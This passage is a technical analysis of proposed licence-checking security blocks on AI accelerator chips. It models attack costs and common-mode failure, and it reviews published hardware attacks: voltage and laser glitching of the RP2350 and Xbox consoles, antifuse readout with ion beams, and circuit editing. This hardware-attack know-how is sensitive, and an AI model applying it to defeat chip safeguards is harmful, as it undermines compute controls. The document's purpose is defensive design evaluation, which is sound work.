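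Suppose, pessimistically, that every block needed a full signature circuit and that protection multiplied its size by 4.6. Each block would then have about 300,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would add just under 4% to an H100's transistor count. One thousand would add less than 0.4%. Ansari is probably right that 40,000 transistors are too few, but blocks several times larger would still take up a small share of the chip. A chip maker would notice a 4% increase, though, and might include fewer blocks.

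The extra area does not guarantee safety either. Moradi and colleagues found that their own protected circuit remained open to some sophisticated attacks. Designers also have to choose which overheads to reduce. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Compact and Low Latency First-Order AES Implementations with Low Randomness* that most recent work on masked AES reduces only one of area, delay and the number of random bits needed, often while increasing the others. A security block can be slow, since it checks a licence only once or twice a day. Random bits are harder to accommodate, because an attacker may try to influence the generator that produces them.

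### Replacing the random numbers and the public key

To limit common-mode failures, Petrie sketches three other kinds of block that a chip could include alongside the main one. He would also use different signature schemes in some blocks, preferably including several that resist attacks by quantum computers.

The first alternative avoids random numbers, whose quality is hard to verify from outside. The block builds each nonce from its own identity number and a count of the licences it has used. It stores this count in antifuses, so no nonce repeats.

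Petrie's 2,000 antifuses cover 1,825 daily licences over five years and leave 175 spare. Every restart uses up a licence, so the spares would allow about 35 restarts a year. Once the block had used its last antifuse, it would never accept a licence again.

Petrie expects several blocks to share the circuit that generates the voltage for burning antifuses, so an attacker who cut off the voltage would affect them all. If a block raised its allowance before burning the antifuse, the attacker could use the same licence indefinitely. Burning the antifuse and confirming the new count before raising the allowance would prevent this, and cutting off the voltage would then only stop the chip.

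Counted nonces are also predictable, so an owner can confirm that they aren't being used to smuggle data. Predictability would also let an authoriser issue licences for a remote site months ahead, but the authoriser could not then stop the chip during those months.

The second alternative replaces the signature with a symmetric key. The manufacturer stores a different 256-bit key in each block's antifuses. The authoriser uses AES to encrypt the block's nonce with that key and sends back the result. The block does the same calculation and compares the answers.

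To show that such blocks are small, Petrie states that an AES circuit with side-channel protection occupies 20 square micrometres in 40-nanometre technology. This looks like a unit error. Even the smallest unprotected circuit has 2,400 gates, and to fit them into that area, each gate's four transistors would have to share a square 91 nanometres wide, little more than twice the technology's nominal 40 nanometres. A gate of that generation typically occupies somewhat less than one square micrometre, so a protected circuit of 6,000 gates would need around 5,000 square micrometres, 250 times his figure.

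The source he cites does not obviously support the smaller figure. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *A Compact AES Hardware Implementation Secure Against 1st-Order Side-Channel Attacks*, report an area saving of at least 55% over the best comparable design. A saving of that size would not reduce thousands of square micrometres to 20.

Petrie's claim that tens of thousands of these blocks would fit into less than 1% of an accelerator still roughly holds after the correction. At 6,000 gates, or 24,000 transistors, each, about 33,000 AES circuits would make up 1% of an H100's transistors. At 11,100 gates each, the number falls to about 18,000. The 2,400-gate circuit handles 128-bit keys. Circuits for 256-bit keys need more storage, and the antifuses that store the keys also take up space.

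### A large secret without cryptography

The third alternative uses no cipher or signature, so a mathematical breakthrough would not affect it. The manufacturer fills 10,000 antifuses in each block with random bits and gives the authoriser a copy. A nonce specifies 50 positions, and a valid licence consists of the 50 bits stored there. Petrie notes that a PUF could supply the secret instead. He is not worried about an attack on the programming voltage here, because the manufacturer can write all the antifuses while the chip is in a trusted facility.

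Every licence reveals part of the secret, since the owner can record which bits it contained. To slow this down, Petrie would issue licences monthly, allowing for about 100 over five years, including some restarts. These would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An attacker would then know, on average, 25 of the 50 bits in a new licence. Guessing the other 25 would mean trying up to 2²⁵ combinations, or about 34 million. With a delay of one second per guess, trying them all would take about a year.

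This estimate assumes that the nonce stays the same while the attacker guesses. If the block draws a new nonce after each wrong guess, the attacker's odds are better, because for some nonces most of the requested bits happen to be known already, and these cases raise the average. Each requested bit has a one-half chance of being known, and if it is not, a guess is right half the time. The attacker therefore gets each bit right with probability 3/4, and all 50 with probability (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million.

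This calculation, which Petrie does not make, gives an expected time of about 20 days instead of a year if each attempt takes one second. He proposes a one-second delay for generating a nonce and another for checking a licence. If each attempt incurs both, the expected time is about 41 days.

Keeping the nonce fixed would not be a reliable remedy. A block that loses its nonce when the power is cut has to draw a new one at every restart, so an attacker could keep restarting it until a favourable nonce appears, then use all the guesses on that one. If each new nonce and each guess took one second, this would take less than two hours on average. Restarting a real accelerator takes longer than a second, but the attack would still take far less than a year. A block should therefore replace its nonce after every wrong guess and rely on a larger secret for security.

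The calculation also shows how large the secret should be. If an attacker knows a fraction f of the secret and each licence contains k bits, the chance of guessing a licence correctly is ((1 + f)/2)ᵏ. The table assumes 100 licences, a new nonce after every wrong guess and one second per attempt.

| Bits in the secret | Bits per licence | Share revealed | Chance per guess | Expected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
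| 10,000 | 50 | One half | 1 in 1.8 million | 20 days |
| 20,000 | 50 | One quarter | 1 in 16 billion | About 500 years |
| 20,000 | 100 | One half | 1 in 3.1 trillion | About 100,000 years |

Doubling the secret would thus be enough against one attacker working on one block. Doubling the length of each licence as well would leave room for more restarts than expected. The share revealed is a worst case, in which no two licences name the same position. The design should assume this case because an owner who can discard nonces can request licences only for those that name new positions. If every licence named positions at random, some would repeat, and 100 licences would reveal about 39% of a 10,000-bit secret.

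Storage would limit how many of these blocks a chip could have. Ten thousand blocks with 20,000 antifuses each would need 200 million antifuses on every chip. The authoriser would have to keep 25 megabytes of secrets per chip, or 25 terabytes for a million chips.

A small number of blocks with a different kind of check may be enough. Suppose 9,000 blocks on a chip check signatures and 1,000 use symmetric keys or large secrets. A thief with the authoriser's signing key could satisfy the 9,000, but the chip would still not work properly if the other 1,000 controlled operations that no workload can avoid. Mixing the checks would not help against a flaw in a part that all the blocks have in common, such as the allowance counter, unless designers also built that part in more than one way.

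## What the number of checks adds to the cost of an attack

Petrie argues that thousands of security blocks would make a chip harder to attack because an attacker has to defeat them all without breaking the chip. How much security this adds depends on a few quantities that nobody has measured, so the values used below are illustrative. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue that a probability model can identify the better of two designs, or the quantity that matters most, even when its inputs are educated guesses.

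### Independent blocks

The earlier calculation for 1,000 checks works for any number. If a chip has N blocks and an attacker has probability s of defeating each one without damage, the chance of unlocking the chip is sᴺ, again assuming that the attempts are independent and that any damage ruins the chip.

| Chance of defeating one block safely (s) | 1,000 blocks | 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
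| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.99999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The share of chips that survive depends on N(1 − s), the average number of ruinous mistakes in a full set of attempts. When this is 1, about 37% of chips survive, and when it is 10, about one in 22,000 does. An attacker who makes a tenth as many mistakes per block therefore cancels out a tenfold increase in the number of blocks.

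With 10,000 blocks and s = 0.999, an attacker would need about 220 million chips to end up with 10,000 working ones. That is eleven times the world's stock of frontier AI chips. With s = 0.9999, the attacker would need only about 27,000. A difference of 0.0009 in s could therefore determine whether an attack is hopeless or merely expensive.

Uncertainty about s also raises the attacker's estimated chance of success. Suppose s is equally likely to be 0.999 or 0.9999. With 10,000 blocks, the attacker's overall chance is the average of 0.00005 and 0.37, or about 0.18. Averaging the two values of s first would give only 0.004. The estimate depends almost entirely on how likely s is to be 0.9999.

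In this model, only damage counts as failure, because an attacker whose attempt fails harmlessly loses only time and can try again. Suppose a brief disturbance makes a block accept a false licence once in 100 tries, and each try takes a second. Working through 10,000 blocks one at a time would take about 12 days. If a licence lasted one day, the licences on the first blocks would run out long before the attacker reached the last. This protection disappears if one disturbance can affect many blocks at once, or if it can set a block's allowance to a very high number.

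### The floor set by common-mode failure

Let c be the probability that the attacker finds a single flaw or attack that defeats every block. The chance of unlocking a chip is then c + (1 − c)sᴺ. With c = 0.01, s = 0.999 and 10,000 blocks, this is 0.01004. Doubling the number of blocks lowers it to 0.01000, and adding more cannot bring it below c. Beyond about 4,600 blocks, the attacker is more likely to find a single flaw or attack that defeats every block than to defeat them all separately.

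Unlike the other risk, a common-mode failure also applies to every chip with the same weakness. If c is 0.01, there is a 1% chance that an attacker can defeat all of these chips this way and a 99% chance that they can defeat none. A common-mode failure is therefore the easiest way to reach Petrie's threshold of 10,000 chips.

Identical blocks share features that could let one attack affect many of them. They accept licences signed with the same private key. They come from one circuit description, so a logical flaw in it appears in all 10,000 blocks. They may share a power supply and clock, and disturbing either could affect many blocks at once. A shared reset signal is another weak point, because the design relies on every allowance being zero after the chip powers on. The same design software processes every block, so a faulty or malicious tool could alter all of them, as could somebody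 at the factory.

If the blocks share a layout, an attacker who has worked out how to alter one safely can repeat the alteration on the others. This does not defeat all 10,000 blocks at once, but it raises s and shortens each attempt. Chips made from the same set of photomasks (the templates used to print the circuits) also share a layout, so the attacker can practise on a few chips and then apply what worked to thousands.

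Engineers in other fields also call this problem common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, describe the nuclear industry as the leader in studying it, beginning with a US reactor safety study in 1975. Using parts of different designs helps with only some of the causes. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, notes that backup diesel generators of different designs may be less likely to fail together because of a design flaw, but will probably still share an environment and maintenance practices. Blocks of different designs on one chip would still share its power supply and temperature.

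### Does a different design fail differently?

Littlewood and Strigini report that the main objection to redundancy in security is that an attacker who can defeat one system can easily defeat a second copy of it. The usual answer is to make the copies different. Most of the evidence on how much their weaknesses would then differ comes from software.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known experiment. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a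 carefully tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs. The reported statistics imply that this would have happened about 126 times if the programs had failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared in programs from different universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so people working separately make the same mistakes there. They also caution that their result concerns one fairly small program and does not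 show that the method never works.

Advocates of the method disputed the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accuses some of them of making inaccurate statements. A recent replication supports the main finding. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI coding agents built on 23 models write programs to the same specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. On a million inputs, two or more of these 48 programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

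The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. It appeared in all three languages and in programs from several agents, so changing the tool or the language did not reliably change the mistake.

Diversity still helped when Ron and colleagues combined the programs into every possible group of three, with each group deciding by majority vote. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. In each of the three languages, there were also 419 inputs on which at least two programs failed together. The vote removed mistakes that only one program made, but mistakes shared by two members of a group remained and set the same kind of floor as c.

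Security blocks face a harder test than these programs did. The experiments used random inputs, which exposed a shared mistake only by chance. An attacker searches for such mistakes deliberately and can exploit one indefinitely after finding it.

### Three ways to make blocks differ

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches to diversity, which they call separation, forced diversity and tailored diversity. Separation avoids common causes of failure, for instance by giving components separate power supplies or design teams, and at best makes their failures independent. Forced diversity requires designers to use different methods, such as different algorithms. Tailored diversity uses knowledge of likely failures to make each component strong where the others are weak, and can in principle make components fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

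Petrie's mix of blocks fits the third approach fairly well, because a stolen signing key does not unlock the blocks that use individual secrets, and a way of reading secrets out of a chip does not unlock the blocks that check signatures. Producing several layouts from one circuit description is a weaker measure. *Common-Mode Failure Mitigation* goes further by describing software that automatically generates circuits with different internal structures from one description of their behaviour, but an error in that description would still reach every version.

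The beta-factor model, one of several that Rausand and Lundteigen cover, gives a simple estimate of the benefit of diversity. It attributes a fixed share of failures to causes that affect all the components together. Suppose each kind of block has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that opens every block of that kind, and a chip has three kinds, all guarding operations that no workload can avoid. If the flaws were independent, the chance of a flaw in all three would be 0.1³, or 0.001. If a tenth of the flaws had causes common to all three kinds, the chance would be about 0.011. Using three kinds would still reduce c to about a ninth of its original value, but adding a fourth would barely reduce it further.

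Each kind of block also needs to be numerous enough to protect the chip by itself. In the earlier example with 9,000 signature blocks and 1,000 of another kind, an attacker who steals the signing key has only the 1,000 left to defeat. At s = 0.999, the attacker would then unlock 37% of the chips attacked, compared with one in 22,000 without the key.

More kinds of block also require more design work and add circuits whose faults could stop a legitimate owner's chip from working. Airbus and Boeing made different decisions about a similar trade-off. According to *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the versions separate would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps to catch errors in the requirements.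 Both companies did use more than one type of processor.

Running identical copies out of step is a cheaper partial remedy. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software and survived 82% of software failures. Many of these failures occurred only when a copy was in a particular state, and the other copy was usually in a different one. Petrie's proposal to vary the timing of the checks at random relies on the same effect. But the Tandem failures were accidental, whereas an attacker can repeat a disturbance until it hits the remaining blocks at the right moment.

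Testing cannot establish that the blocks are independent enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence where the required failure rates are extremely low. According to Littlewood and colleagues, testers need to see about 4,600 uses without a failure to be 99% confident that a system fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. By the same rule, they would need to see about 100,000 unsuccessful attacks to confirm with the same confidence that an attack unlocks at most one chip in 22,000. These tests would provide no evidence about an attack that the testers had not thought of.

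Knight and Leveson point out that hardware designers analyse what could make components fail together and change the design to remove it, rather than relying on chance differences between the components. For security blocks, this would mean examining the shared key, circuit description, power supply, clock, reset and design tools one by one.

### The cost of editing circuits

The number of blocks matters most against an attacker who has to alter each one physically. Suppose an edit with a focused ion beam takes one hour, each chip needs 10,000 edits, and the attacker wants 10,000 chips. The edits would take 100 million machine-hours, equivalent to about 11,400 machines running nonstop for a year. At $100 per hour, they would cost $10 billion, ten times the budget of Petrie's main attacker.

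The next table changes one assumption at a time. The rows where an edit can ruin the chip assume that the attacker notices the damage at once and moves on to a new chip. The costs cover only machine time.

| Assumption | Edits per working chip | Machine-years for 10,000 chips | Cost at $100 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 edits of one hour, none of them harmful | 10,000 | 11,400 | $10 billion |
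| Each edit takes six minutes | 10,000 | 1,140 | $1 billion |
| Defeating half of the blocks is enough | 5,000 | 5,700 | $5 billion |
| One edit in 10,000 ruins the chip | 17,200 | 19,600 | $17 billion |
| One edit in 1,000 ruins the chip | 22 million | 25 million | $22 trillion |
| One edit to a shared circuit disables every check | 1 | 1.1 | $1 million |

The cost is proportional to the time per edit and the number of blocks. The risk of damage has a much larger effect, because an edit that ruins a chip also wastes all the earlier work on it. The most important assumption is that each edit defeats only one block. If a shared circuit lets one edit defeat 10,000 blocks, the cost falls by a factor of 10,000, and neither the number of blocks nor the difficulty of each edit can compensate for that.

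The same figures give a rough design target. At $100 per hour, $1 billion pays for ten million hours, or 1,000 one-hour edits on each of 10,000 chips. If each chip required more than 1,000 such edits, the attack would exceed the attacker's budget even if the chips and the research were free. If automation cut each edit to six minutes, the threshold would rise to 10,000 edits per chip.

### Must every block fall?

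Petrie writes that an attacker has to disable the majority of the blocks, rather than all of them, because a fault in any local part of the chip would make the overall computation faulty. If that were true, disabling a majority would not be enough, since the blocks left halted would still make the result faulty.

The difference is large when edits can damage the chip. At s = 0.999, about one chip in 22,000 survives 10,000 edits, compared with one in 149 for 5,000 edits. Whether the attack takes 10,000 edits or 5,000 depends on where the blocks are and how much of the chip the attacker wants to use.

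A chip can be treated as a graph whose points are memories, switches and arithmetic units and whose lines are the connections between them. A useful path takes data from memory through a calculation and back. To use a path, the attacker has to defeat every block on it. The path with the fewest blocks therefore determines how much effort the first useful result takes. If a useful path has no blocks, the attacker can get a result without defeating any, however many blocks the rest of the chip contains.

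Petrie proposes a layout audit to confirm that each path has several blocks controlling it. This would guarantee only that an attacker has to defeat several blocks, not thousands, to get some use out of the chip. But a single path would provide little computing, and an attacker who wanted more would have to open many paths.

Accelerators can work with some cores switched off, which an attacker could also exploit. Suppose a chip has 100 cores and 10,000 blocks, and damage inside a core ruins only that core, while damage to a circuit that all the cores use ruins the chip. The table compares three ways to place the blocks, with s = 0.999. The last column assumes a chip costs $30,000, an hour of editing costs $100, and the attacker abandons a core or chip as soon as an edit ruins it.

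| Where the blocks are | Edits before any core works | Edits for half the cores | Average share of the chip recovered | Cost per whole chip's worth of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on circuits that every core needs | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.005% | $2.9 billion |
| Half on such circuits, 50 in each core | 5,050 | 7,500 | 0.6% | $21 million |
| 100 in each core | 100 | 5,000 | 90% | $1.1 million |

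All three chips have the same number of blocks, but the attacker's cost varies by a factor of more than 2,000. If the blocks are inside the cores, a mistake disables 1% of the chip instead of all of it. The exponent in sᴺ is then 100, the number of blocks in one core, rather than 10,000. Most of the advantage Petrie expects from having many blocks comes from blocks whose failure would disable the whole chip.

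Thousands of blocks may be difficult to fit on circuits that every core needs, because these circuits are likely to be busy and Petrie wants to place blocks where the timing has some slack. A large interface may also consist of many parallel lanes, and an attacker might then use some lanes without the others. A real design would probably fall between the second and third rows.

Even in the third row, one chip's worth of computing costs $1.1 million, eleven times the $100,000 per chip that a $1 billion project can afford. The design would therefore still deter this attacker if each edit took an hour and there were no shortcut. If one edit to a shared circuit were enough, an unlocked chip would cost $30,100, hardly more than the chip itself.

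Cost per unit of unlocked computing is a better measure of strength than the number of blocks or the cost of a complete unlock. It includes the cost of chips that the attacker ruins, accounts for the computing from chips that only partly work, and can be compared directly with the cost of the attacker's other sources of computing power. A fair comparison must also spread the attacker's research costs over all the chips and account for the extra equipment that half-working chips need, which is about twice as many servers and network connections for the same amount of computing.

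### Computing with some blocks still halted

An attacker might also leave some blocks halted and accept the errors they cause. Petrie asserts that any faulty part makes the whole computation faulty, but does not test this. The claim is convincing for calculations that have to be exact, but AI models need less exactness, since developers routinely train and run them with heavily rounded numbers.

Errors would affect many results even if few blocks were halted. Suppose one adder in 10,000 is faulty and software distributes the work at random. A result that depends on 10,000 additions then has a 63% chance of including at least one done by a faulty adder. The effect on the result depends on the size of the error. Dropping one small term from a long sum barely changes it, but returning zero at the last step loses the whole sum.

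Attackers could also adapt their workload to the faults. If they knew which adders were halted, they could arrange a model's calculations so that those adders handled only zeros, or train the model on the faulty chip so that it learned to compensate. They would have less scope to do this with a halted switch, because a data packet that goes to the wrong place can overwrite other data, and one that never arrives can leave the rest of the chip waiting for it.

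Before making a chip, designers could simulate its circuit with different numbers of blocks halted, run a small training job on it, and record how much useful work the circuit still does. The attacker's software in this test should be free to avoid the halted blocks, because a crash in an ordinary program shows only that the program was not written for a damaged chip. Until someone runs such a test, blocks that control routing and memory addresses are a safer choice than blocks that perform individual additions.

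## What physical attacks on chips have achieved

The cost estimates for attacking thousands of blocks assume that an attacker must disturb or edit them one by one, and that this is slow and risky. Published attacks on microcontrollers and game consoles give some idea of whether that is realistic. None of them targeted AI accelerators, but some of the chips had defences much like the ones Petrie proposes.

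### Five attacks on one microcontroller

The best-documented target is the RP2350, a cheap microcontroller (a small self-contained processor) that Raspberry Pi released in August 2024. It verifies the signature on its firmware, monitors its voltage for disturbances, and inserts random delays to make it harder for attackers to time a fault. According to Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency*, the company offered $10,000 for reading a secret out of the chip's antifuse memory. After a month without a winner, it doubled the prize to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year. It received four valid entries and paid the full prize for each. Hextree, a security firm the company had commissioned to test the chip, found a fifth attack.

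Two of the attacks disturbed a supply voltage. Aedan Cullen disturbed the supply to the antifuse memory, so the chip misread its security settings and allowed debugging. Marius Muench made the processor skip a single instruction and run unsigned code. Kévin Courdesses fired a laser pulse at the back of the chip, which made it check the signature of genuine firmware but run his own. Hextree used two electromagnetic pulses to stop the chip from locking its memory. The security firm IOActive read the antifuses with an ion beam.

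Except for the ion beam, the equipment was cheap. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of Cullen's equipment at well under $1,000 and that of Courdesses's home-built laser system at under €1,000. *Fraktal Unveils a Low-Cost Open Source Raspberry Pi Pico-Powered Laser Fault Injection* describes a published laser design that costs about $500, compared with the hundreds of thousands of euros that laboratories used to need for equipment. Success rates can also be high enough to be practical. The blogger mkesenheimer measured a rate of 2.5% per attempt for a voltage fault on this chip in *Glitching the Raspberry Pico with a Raspberry Pico*.

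Most of the effort went into finding the weaknesses. Muench spent several months finding his, with many dead ends. Other people can repeat an attack once it is published, although *Reproducing the RP2350 OTP Power Glitch Attack* (Bits and Bytes Security, 2026) describes pitfalls in repeating Cullen's. Cullen's attack and the laser attack also require irreversible changes to every chip attacked, according to the *USENIX WOOT’25 Artifact Appendix* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025). The other two fault attacks do not, which makes them easier to use on many chips. Raspberry Pi fixed the weaknesses behind all four fault attacks in later revisions of the chip, but *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists no such fix for the antifuse readout.

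The attackers got past detectors and random timing, both of which Petrie also proposes. Muench and colleagues explain that Raspberry Pi had calibrated the voltage detectors for a 150 MHz clock, but the code that Muench attacked ran from a slower one. Electromagnetic faults act on a small area and can miss the detectors altogether. The RP2350 has only four detectors, according to IOActive's *Characterizing the Raspberry Pico 2 FI Countermeasures*. Putting a detector in each of 10,000 blocks would leave fewer gaps, but any blind spot in the detector's design would be repeated in every block.

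Hextree also found that an attacker could measure the random delays from outside, which made them weaker than they had looked. Raspberry Pi afterwards lowered its estimates of how well its detectors work, how hard it is to inject several faults when the timing is uncertain, and how much a laser attack costs.

### Two game consoles

Microsoft's original Xbox One, launched in 2013, is a harder target. The abstract of *Hacking the Xbox One*, Markus Gaasedelen's 2026 talk at the RE//verse conference, describes start-up code that Microsoft built to withstand several deliberate faults from an attacker with physical access to the console. The design combined random delays, redundant checks and special hardware countermeasures. Nobody had publicly broken it in about 12 years.

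Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's security with two voltage faults on one power rail. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One*, the first fault switches off the chip's memory protection and the second diverts the processor into the attacker's code. Each works about 1% of the time, so both work in about one in 10,000 attempts. XboxDynasty's *Xbox One* gives a rate of one in a million. At one attempt per second, the average wait would be about three hours at the higher rate and 12 days at the lower. Gaasedelen also needed millions of trial runs to find settings that worked.

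Gaasedelen overcame the console's random delays by using faint signals, such as changes in power consumption, to work out how far the start-up had got. XboxDynasty reports that the attack does not affect the later Xbox One S and X, which have further protections, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* describes it as impractical for widespread use.

Owners of the older Xbox 360 can defeat its security with one cheap part and some soldering, because the attack has become a product. Since 2011, they have used a modchip, a small added circuit that disturbs the processor's reset signal at the right moment. Modchips typically cost less than $100, according to Keysight. Tom's Hardware's *Modder finishes nine-year Xbox 360 voltage glitch mod with a $4 microcontroller* reports that a hobbyist finished such a modification in 2026, using a cheap microcontroller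 to program a modchip he had bought in 2017. The right moment differs between hardware revisions, but somebody else had already published timing files.

### Can one disturbance reach every block?

Petrie considers glitches "usually unreliable" and expects that an attacker would have to repeat them on thousands of separate circuits. Whether that much repetition is needed depends on how the disturbance spreads. Voltage and clock faults travel through wiring that many circuits share. According to Raspberry Pi's *Understanding RP2350's security features*, electromagnetic pulses and lasers cause faults in a small part of the chip.

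Suppose all 10,000 blocks on a chip share a power supply and check false licences at random moments. Each voltage disturbance has a 1% chance of making any given block accept a false licence, which unlocks it for a day. The first disturbance unlocks about 100 blocks, the second another 99, and so on. Unlocking every block takes about 970 disturbances on average, or 16 minutes at one per second, compared with 12 days if the attacker targets one block at a time. Random timing therefore stops an attacker from unlocking the whole chip with one disturbance, but may not stop one who can use a thousand.

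This example favours the attacker by assuming that a disturbance never crashes the chip or resets a block. If each disturbance also caused Petrie's detectors to clear the allowances of 10% of the blocks already unlocked, the unlocked share would level off at about 9% (0.01 ÷ 0.11). If it cleared only 1%, the share would level off at half. The detectors therefore don't have to catch every fault, as long as they clear allowances at least as fast as the attacker gains them. However, the attacks on the RP2350 suggest that a skilled attacker will look for a disturbance that the detectors miss, in which case the figure of 970 applies again.

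Designers could divide the authorisation blocks among separately regulated power supplies, so that one disturbance reaches only some of them. It is unclear how sharp a disturbance at the supply pins of a large accelerator would still be when it reached individual circuits, since an accelerator draws far more current than a microcontroller or a console. A chip maker could find out fairly cheaply by adding small test circuits to a chip, disturbing the chip's supply and counting how many of the test circuits fail together.

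Such attacks may also work against a security block, even though it runs no ordinary software whose instructions an attacker could skip. The compact signature circuits that Wenger and Hutter built are tiny processors with a stored program. Cullen's attack also succeeded against fixed logic, through the power supply to the antifuse memory. If security blocks that read their keys from antifuses have a similar weakness, it could affect every block on the same supply.

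Lasers are a smaller threat to this design because they would be hard to use on running accelerators. At a 1% success rate, keeping 10,000 blocks unlocked with one-day licences would take about 12 pulses a second on every accelerator for as long as it was in use. Getting the laser to the back of the chip, where the heat sink normally sits, while the accelerator runs at full power would be harder still. Petrie's main attacker could afford the equipment, since 10,000 laser systems at €1,000 each would cost €10 million, about 1% of that attacker's budget.

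### Reading antifuses

Manufacturers have marketed antifuses as almost impossible to read. The standard method was to cut through an antifuse and image the cross-section, which cost roughly $3,000 each time. *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) estimates that reading a 256-bit key this way would cost more than half a million dollars.

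The IOActive team found a much cheaper method. They exposed the RP2350's antifuse array and scanned it with a focused ion beam (FIB), under which programmed cells look brighter because they drain away the beam's charge. They needed three days and two test chips to work out how the memory was arranged. After that, each target took about a day of preparation and a few hours with the beam. Scanning a section of 4,096 cells took about an hour. Zonenberg and colleagues found a university that rents its FIB for about $200 an hour, or roughly twice that with an operator. Keysight puts the price at $400 to $600 an hour with an operator, and the time at several days per chip.

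The readout is incomplete, because the cells share contacts in pairs and the image shows only whether at least one cell in each pair is programmed. An attacker can still recover the whole key if it is paired with blank cells, which Zonenberg and colleagues think will be common. A designer can hide the key by storing the opposite of each bit in the other cell of its pair, which makes every pair look the same. The team expects attackers to eventually find a way around this.

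Attacks that read stored data do not threaten a block that holds only a public key, because designers have to protect that key from being changed but not from being read. They do threaten the symmetric-key and large-secret variants, where an attacker who reads the secrets can produce licences. For this reason, Zonenberg and colleagues recommend public-key methods, or at least a different key in every device.

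Using different keys helps because the readout destroys the chip. The team dissolved the package and polished away most of the wiring, so the RP2350 they read could never work again. If every block on every accelerator has its own secret, the secrets an attacker extracts this way unlock only the destroyed chip. The readout becomes dangerous if several chips share a secret, or if the memory holds a private identity key that the attacker can load into another device.

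Larger secrets would also raise the cost. Scanning 1,000 blocks with 256-bit keys would take about 63 hours at 4,096 bits an hour and cost $25,000 at $400 an hour. If each block instead held 20,000 secret bits, the scan would take about 4,900 hours and cost around $2 million. Both figures leave out the paired cells, and both would be higher if the smaller cells on a newer chip slowed the work.

### Looking through the back of the chip

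Attackers who want to use the chip afterwards need to read its secrets while it still works. Side-channel attacks do this from outside the chip, while optical probing observes the circuits directly. Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an engineer can focus a laser through the back of a chip and observe how the reflection changes as transistors switch. Chip makers use such methods to find faults, but an attacker could use them to watch a block as it reads its key.

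Modern accelerators are difficult to attack with infrared light, which cannot form a spot much smaller than about 200 nanometres even inside silicon. On the newest processes, a spot of that size covers several transistors. The attacker also has to thin the silicon on the back of every chip. According to Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution*, optical tools cannot reach the transistors of current chips without this step.

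Chip makers are starting to move the power wiring to the back of the chip, and thinning such a chip would destroy its power connections. Thermo Fisher expects engineers to cut a small window with an ion beam instead, without harming the chip's performance. It sells the tool for this, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as serious and solvable. Power wiring on the back still looks like a real obstacle to an attacker who wants to read thousands of blocks scattered over a chip, because each window gives access to only a small area.

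Blocks that hold only a public key have no secret for optical probing to read, but probing could still help an attacker learn when a block makes its decision and so time a fault. Optical probing is a more serious threat to symmetric-key blocks than the antifuse readout, but with a different key in every block, the attacker would have to repeat the work for each.

### Editing circuits below 7 nanometres

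Circuit editing is an established industrial technique that engineers use to test a correction on a finished chip before they pay for a new production run. Tan, Hallstein and colleagues write in *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit* that it has been a critical step in debugging Intel's products since 1989. The work needs a skilled operator, according to an Electronic Design interview with a manager at Thermo Fisher.

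Petrie argues that accelerators made on processes below 7 nanometres have features too small for most common editing tools, such as gallium ion beams, to resolve. The study he cites is about limitations at the 14-nanometre node, so he is extending its findings to newer chips.

Focused ion beams can be narrower than the spacing between the closest wires on a modern chip. *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* reports gallium beams less than 7 nanometres wide, and says helium and neon beams could be 1 nanometre wide or less. Chip features are larger than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. On processes called 7 to 3 nanometres, the closest wires are still roughly 20 to 40 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre, and wires in the upper layers are much wider. Signals in the upper layers are therefore easier to cut, so designers should keep a block's most important signals in the lowest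 layers.

A cut can be wider than the beam that makes it, because ions scatter inside the material and knock out atoms over a larger area. The sample also drifts under the beam, and *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* gives a drift limit of 2 to 3 nanometres a minute for future machines. At that rate, the beam would move 120 to 180 nanometres during a one-hour edit, far enough to cross several wires, unless the operator kept realigning it. Ion beams can also do unexpected damage. In one of the IOActive team's tests, polishing the chip with a broad argon beam programmed every antifuse in the array, although cutting small areas with the FIB did not appear to harm the data.

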